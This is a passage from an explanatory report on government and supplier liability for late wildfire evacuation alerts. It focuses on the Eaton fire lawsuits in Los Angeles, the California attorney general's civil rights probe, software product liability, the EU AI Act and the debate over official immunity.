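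The insurers' warning claim survived the appeal. They pointed to the park's fire plan, which required a warning if a fire posed a threat, and the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether events had triggered that duty. More than seven years after the fire, the courts had still not decided whether the Park Service had to warn anyone. The three appeals judges disagreed on parts of the case, and Li (2025), in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, treats the case as central to the question of government liability in emergencies.

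Under these rulings, whether a forecast matters legally depends on the decision involved. A manager who ignores a prediction when choosing how to fight a fire is probably immune. But if a rule requires staff to warn a town once a fire threatens it, a prediction that the fire will reach the town may be evidence that the duty has begun.

Liability can then depend heavily on how the rule is worded. Suppose a model gives a fire a 20% chance of reaching a town within two days. If the plan says staff "must warn the town if a fire threatens it," lawyers can argue for years over whether 20% is a threat. If the plan requires a warning at 10%, the recorded forecast would show that staff had to warn the town. If the plan says only that staff "may consider" a warning, the agency would probably keep its immunity whatever the model predicted.

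An agency that adopts a strict evacuation trigger to protect residents may be easier to sue if its staff fail to act on it. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague plans, while reviewers of late evacuations, as in Saskatchewan, want clear triggers agreed in advance.

### The Los Angeles lawsuits

Los Angeles County and Edison are the two main opponents in the Eaton fire litigation. The county sued first, in March 2025, to recover its costs from Edison, whose equipment it blamed for the fire, according to the county's *LA County Sues Edison Over Eaton Fire* (2025). County investigators later concluded that electricity had arced on one of the company's out-of-service towers, as CBS News' *California's Eaton Fire in Altadena sparked by SoCal Edison electric tower* reports.

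Edison, which was being sued over the fire, filed claims against other organizations in January 2026, PBS reported. Those organizations included the county's fire and sheriff's departments, its emergency management office, local water suppliers and Genasys, according to Firehouse's *Los Angeles County Fire, Sheriff's Departments Sued by Power Company*. Edison wanted the court to divide the fault among them and make them reimburse part of what it might have to pay, according to the Daily Journal's *SCE files cross-complaint seeking to shift Eaton Fire liability* (2026). Edison therefore had a financial reason to claim that alerts were late, but residents of west Altadena had been making the same complaint for a year.

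Judge Laura Seigle rejected that claim on June 30, 2026. She held that state law gives the sheriff's department and the emergency management office broad immunity, as Insurance Journal's *Edison Gets Mixed Rulings on Bid to Spread Blame for LA Wildfire* (2026) reports. She also dismissed claims over the county's firefighting decisions, according to the Daily Journal's *Edison's Eaton Fire vegetation claims against county may proceed* (2026).

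The judge was ruling on a demurrer, which asks only whether the law would allow a claim if everything in the complaint were true, and so did not decide whether the alerts were timely. Edison said timely alerts could have saved most of the 19 people who died, but under this ruling the county would be immune even if that were true. The county would probably also be immune if a bereaved family sued it directly over the alerts.

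The county argued that dry plants are a natural condition of undeveloped land, but the judge allowed the claim over brush to continue. The table compares this claim with others from the Los Angeles fires.

| Claim | Against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Late alerts, Eaton fire | Los Angeles County | Barred by immunity, June 2026 |
| Overgrown brush, Eaton fire | Los Angeles County | Allowed to continue, June 2026 |
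| Too little water, Eaton fire | Three water districts | Rejected as too vague, June 2026 |
| Too little water, Palisades fire | Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | Allowed to continue, February 2026 |
| Defective alert software, Eaton fire | Genasys | Pending in May 2026 |

The claim over water in the Palisades fire relies on a California doctrine called inverse condemnation, which requires public bodies to pay for damage their public works cause to private property. Owners do not have to prove negligence. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Demurrers* (2026) let every claim against the city and its utility go forward but dismissed two of the claims against the state. Claims Journal's *LA Fire Victims Suing City Utility for Billions Win Major Ruling* (2026) calls the decision a significant victory for victims. The utility said in March that it would appeal.

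If the rulings stand, someone whose house burned because a hydrant ran dry may have a claim against the government, but someone whose mother died because an evacuation alert came late probably doesn't. This is because inverse condemnation covers property, and a late alert results from a decision rather than from failed infrastructure such as a pipe.

The first Eaton trial was due to start in January 2027 with eight households. The Daily Journal's *Edison plans bid to delay first Eaton Fire bellwether trial* (2026) reports that Edison said in August 2026 it would ask for a delay because the official investigation into the fire's cause had arrived late. With the alert claims gone, the county's evacuation decisions may come up at the trial only as background.

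### The civil rights investigation in west Altadena

On February 12, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into Los Angeles County's response to the Eaton fire. It was his office's first civil rights investigation of a wildfire, according to Bloomberg Government's *LA County’s Eaton Fire Response to Be Investigated by Bonta* (2026). The fire damaged the homes of nearly 60% of Altadena's Black households, and most of the deaths were in west Altadena, a historically Black community.

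Investigators are asking whether unlawful discrimination by race, disability or age delayed the evacuation notice, Newsday (2026) reports. They are also using a theory called disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful even if the agency didn't intend to discriminate, provided it harms one group much more than others and the agency lacks a good enough reason for it. Citygate, the county's consultant, found no sign of bias in commanders' decisions, but the county's methods could still have put some groups at greater risk.

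The fire began nearer the eastern neighborhoods and first spread east, so the county can plausibly argue that commanders had a reason unrelated to race for warning those neighborhoods first. That reason explains the county's decisions in the early evening much better than its decisions in the hours after deputies began reporting fire west of Lake Avenue. Investigators could also ask, for example, whether the county had any procedure for giving earlier warnings to older and disabled residents who need extra time to leave.

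The inquiry can also avoid some limits on lawsuits. California's firefighting immunity restricts claims for money, but section 814 of the Government Code preserves the right to seek other remedies, such as an order to change a procedure. Sylvie Andrews, a fire survivor, told the Los Angeles Times that only the attorney general had "the authority and subpoena power" to examine whether the county had violated residents' civil rights. *Climate Justice Moves to States With California's Fire Probe* (Spoto, 2026) describes the investigation as a possible model for other states, since the federal government has retreated from this kind of enforcement. It is unclear when Bonta's office will report.

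### Can people sue the company that made the software?

A private supplier does not automatically share its customer's immunity. In November 2025 the family of Stacey Darden, who died in the Eaton fire at 54, sued Edison and Genasys. *She died in the Eaton fire*, by Jarvie and Castleman, describes the complaint. Darden lived about five blocks west of Lake Avenue and was following the news for evacuation orders. The only order for her neighborhood reached her phone at 5:43 a.m., more than two hours after she is thought to have last used it.

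The family's lawyers say the software was defective because it relied on zones drawn in advance, and those zones did not account for elderly and sick people who needed more time. Genasys denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive told shareholders in March 2025 that the system was working during the fire.

Darden's habits help her family's case, since someone watching for an order would probably have obeyed one. The claim about the zones looks weaker, because West Altadena had zones that night and the command post did not ask for orders there until about 3:00 a.m. Local agencies also revise and approve the zones, so Genasys could argue that any flaw in the boundaries was partly the agencies' fault.

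Who is responsible may depend on when officials selected Darden's zone. The county sent orders to 13 zones west of Lake Avenue at 3:25 a.m. If hers was among them, something delayed the message by more than two hours, and the software or the phone network may have been at fault. If officials selected her zone only shortly before 5:43, the delay was a human decision, and the county is probably immune from liability for it.

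The false alert of January 9, 2025, fits the usual idea of a defective product much better. Staff selected the correct area, but the software left it out of the message it sent. The alert mostly caused fear and confusion, though, and it is hard to base a large legal claim on those. Many deaths followed the delay in west Altadena, but nobody has shown that the software caused the delay.

A fire forecast would be even harder to call defective. California courts can ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A spread model whose predicted speeds are off by 47% on average may still be better than a commander's guess. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the supplier had hidden a known error, such as a tendency to underestimate how fast timber fires spread, or had mapped the fire's predicted edge as a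 single line when it knew the range of possible positions was wide. Publishing error rates would therefore protect a careful supplier as well as its customers.

Courts have also disagreed over whether software is a "product". If a court decides that it is, an injured person may be able to win by proving that the software was defective, but if the court treats it as a service, the person generally has to prove that the company was negligent. The Darden family has made both defect and negligence claims.

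Software companies commonly use their contracts to disclaim accuracy and cap what they owe a customer. These terms can prevent a county from recovering much from its supplier. They normally do not bind a resident who never signed the contract, but a company can still cite them as evidence that it told officials not to rely on the software alone.

Even a successful claim against Genasys might not recover much money. The company told investors in May 2026 that it could not estimate its possible losses from the Darden lawsuit or from Edison's claim. It had $931,000 in cash at the end of March, and its software business had brought in $4.7 million in six months. If a court held it responsible for 1% of $1 billion in damages, it would owe $10 million, slightly more than a year of software revenue at that rate. Insurance might cover some of that.

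It is unclear whether any supplier has ever paid damages over a wildfire forecast or alert.

### What European law requires

The European Union regulates some of these tools before anything goes wrong. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide which emergencies get help first. The maker must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, keep automatic logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

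These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

The category covers only some of the tools used in an evacuation. Software used to score new fires and decide how many engines to send, as California's could be, would probably fall within it. A map of evacuation zones probably would not, and a simulation that runs on fixed equations may not count as AI under the Act. European rules could therefore be stricter for a program that sorts emergency calls than for one that predicts whether a fire will reach a town.

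A separate EU law on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for death, injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in technically complex cases. The company cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. Under a law like this, the Darden family would not have to argue that alert software is a product.

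### Would more liability lead to better warnings?

People who want to narrow the immunities argue that agencies take more care to avoid harm they have to pay for. Lawsuits can also force an agency to release documents it would rather withhold, and they compensate victims, which a review cannot do. Compensation from an agency matters most when nobody else is at fault. Families in Altadena can still claim against Edison, but lightning started the fires at Jasper and the Grand Canyon, so victims there have no power company to sue.

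Defenders of immunity worry that without it, officials would order far too many people out. The standard legal test of negligence can show when this would happen. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. For an evacuation, this test sets the same threshold a careful official would use, which is the cost of evacuating divided by the loss it would prevent. If an evacuation would cost $2 million and prevent a $40 million loss, the threshold is 5%, so an official who declined to evacuate on a 3% forecast would not be negligent, even if the town then burned.

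In theory, then, liability would encourage exactly the right number of evacuations, but jurors would know that the town had burned, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Suppose officials expect a jury to treat a 3% chance as if it had been 10%. To be safe from a lawsuit, they would have to evacuate whenever the forecast chance was above about 1.5%. At that level, 98 or 99 of every 100 orders would be unnecessary.

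Residents would bear most of the burden of those extra evacuations, but few would sue over an unnecessary order, because the loss to each household is small. If officials were liable only for late orders, they would have even more reason to act early, since inquiries already blame them more for acting late than for acting too soon. Erring on the early side is easier to defend for a warning, which burdens residents much less than an order.

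Liability could also lead agencies to make or save fewer forecasts, because a saved prediction map can be damaging evidence against an official who ignored it, even though it can protect one who acted reasonably on it. During the Kilmore East fire, staff finished an accurate alert at 3:02 p.m., but nobody released it for more than two hours. An agency that feared lawsuits might respond by releasing alerts faster, or by barring staff from drafting them unless their control center is in charge of the fire.

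Taxpayers bear the cost when a public body loses a lawsuit, and costs can begin before any verdict. The Los Angeles water utility cited a credit downgrade when it said it would appeal the Palisades ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA City Utility to Appeal Fire Ruling, Cites Credit Downgrade* (2026). A lower credit rating generally makes borrowing more expensive, which leaves less money for infrastructure such as pipes and pumps.

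The case for immunity is strong for a commander's decisions during a fire. It is much weaker for training the people who send alerts, testing new software and keeping zone maps up to date, because agencies do that work beforehand and not in a few minutes under pressure. Better preparation would have helped in most of the failures in Los Angeles County. A legislature could also limit immunity to agencies that saved the forecasts they received, the probability they assumed that the fire would arrive and their reason for waiting. Officials would then have a reason to keep predictions instead of avoiding them. Because these records take time to fill in, the rule would have to accept a recorded radio message or a one-line note during the first hours.

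### What reviews and audits can do instead

So far, the public has learned much more about the Eaton evacuation from reviews than from the courts. The McChrystal Group reported eight months after the fire, Citygate after 16 months, the Fire Safety Research Institute after almost 21 and the state auditor after nearly 23. The first trial could not begin until two years after the fire, and it concerns Edison.

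Reviewers can also look at a whole system, while a court looks at one defendant's duty to one victim. The Fire Safety Research Institute concluded that no single failure explained the disaster, a finding more useful to a governor than to a plaintiff suing one defendant. Becker pointed out that this leaves open who has to fix a system when everyone in it shares the blame.

Agencies that commission their own reviews can influence what those reviews cover. Citygate's main analysis covered 9:00 p.m. to 6:00 a.m., according to Los Angeles County's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026). Commanders had set Lake Avenue as the evacuation's western limit more than an hour and a half before that period. The state auditor, who does not work for the county, was freer to ask whether alerts came late.

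Reviewers usually cannot make anyone act on their advice. According to *State audit of response to Eaton and Palisades fires echoes earlier reports* (Stone, 2026), the audit's findings and recommendations resembled those of earlier reports. Agreement among separate reviewers makes the findings more credible. It may also mean that the county had not yet fixed the problems, although the audit examined the January 2025 response and some changes came later. A dated public list of recommendations, showing which ones each agency had completed, would let residents see whether the problems remained.

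Voters can punish officials who ignore a review, but Altadena's have little power to do so, even if they all vote on the evacuation alone. About 42,000 people lived there before the fire, which is about 2% of the roughly 2 million people each of the county's five elected supervisors represents. The town is unincorporated, so it has no mayor or city council and relies on county agencies. An opinion article, CalMatters' *Did Altadena’s unincorporated status play a role in safety lapses* (2026), discusses whether this contributed to the failures, and reports that most residents polled said they received no warning and never saw a firefighter.
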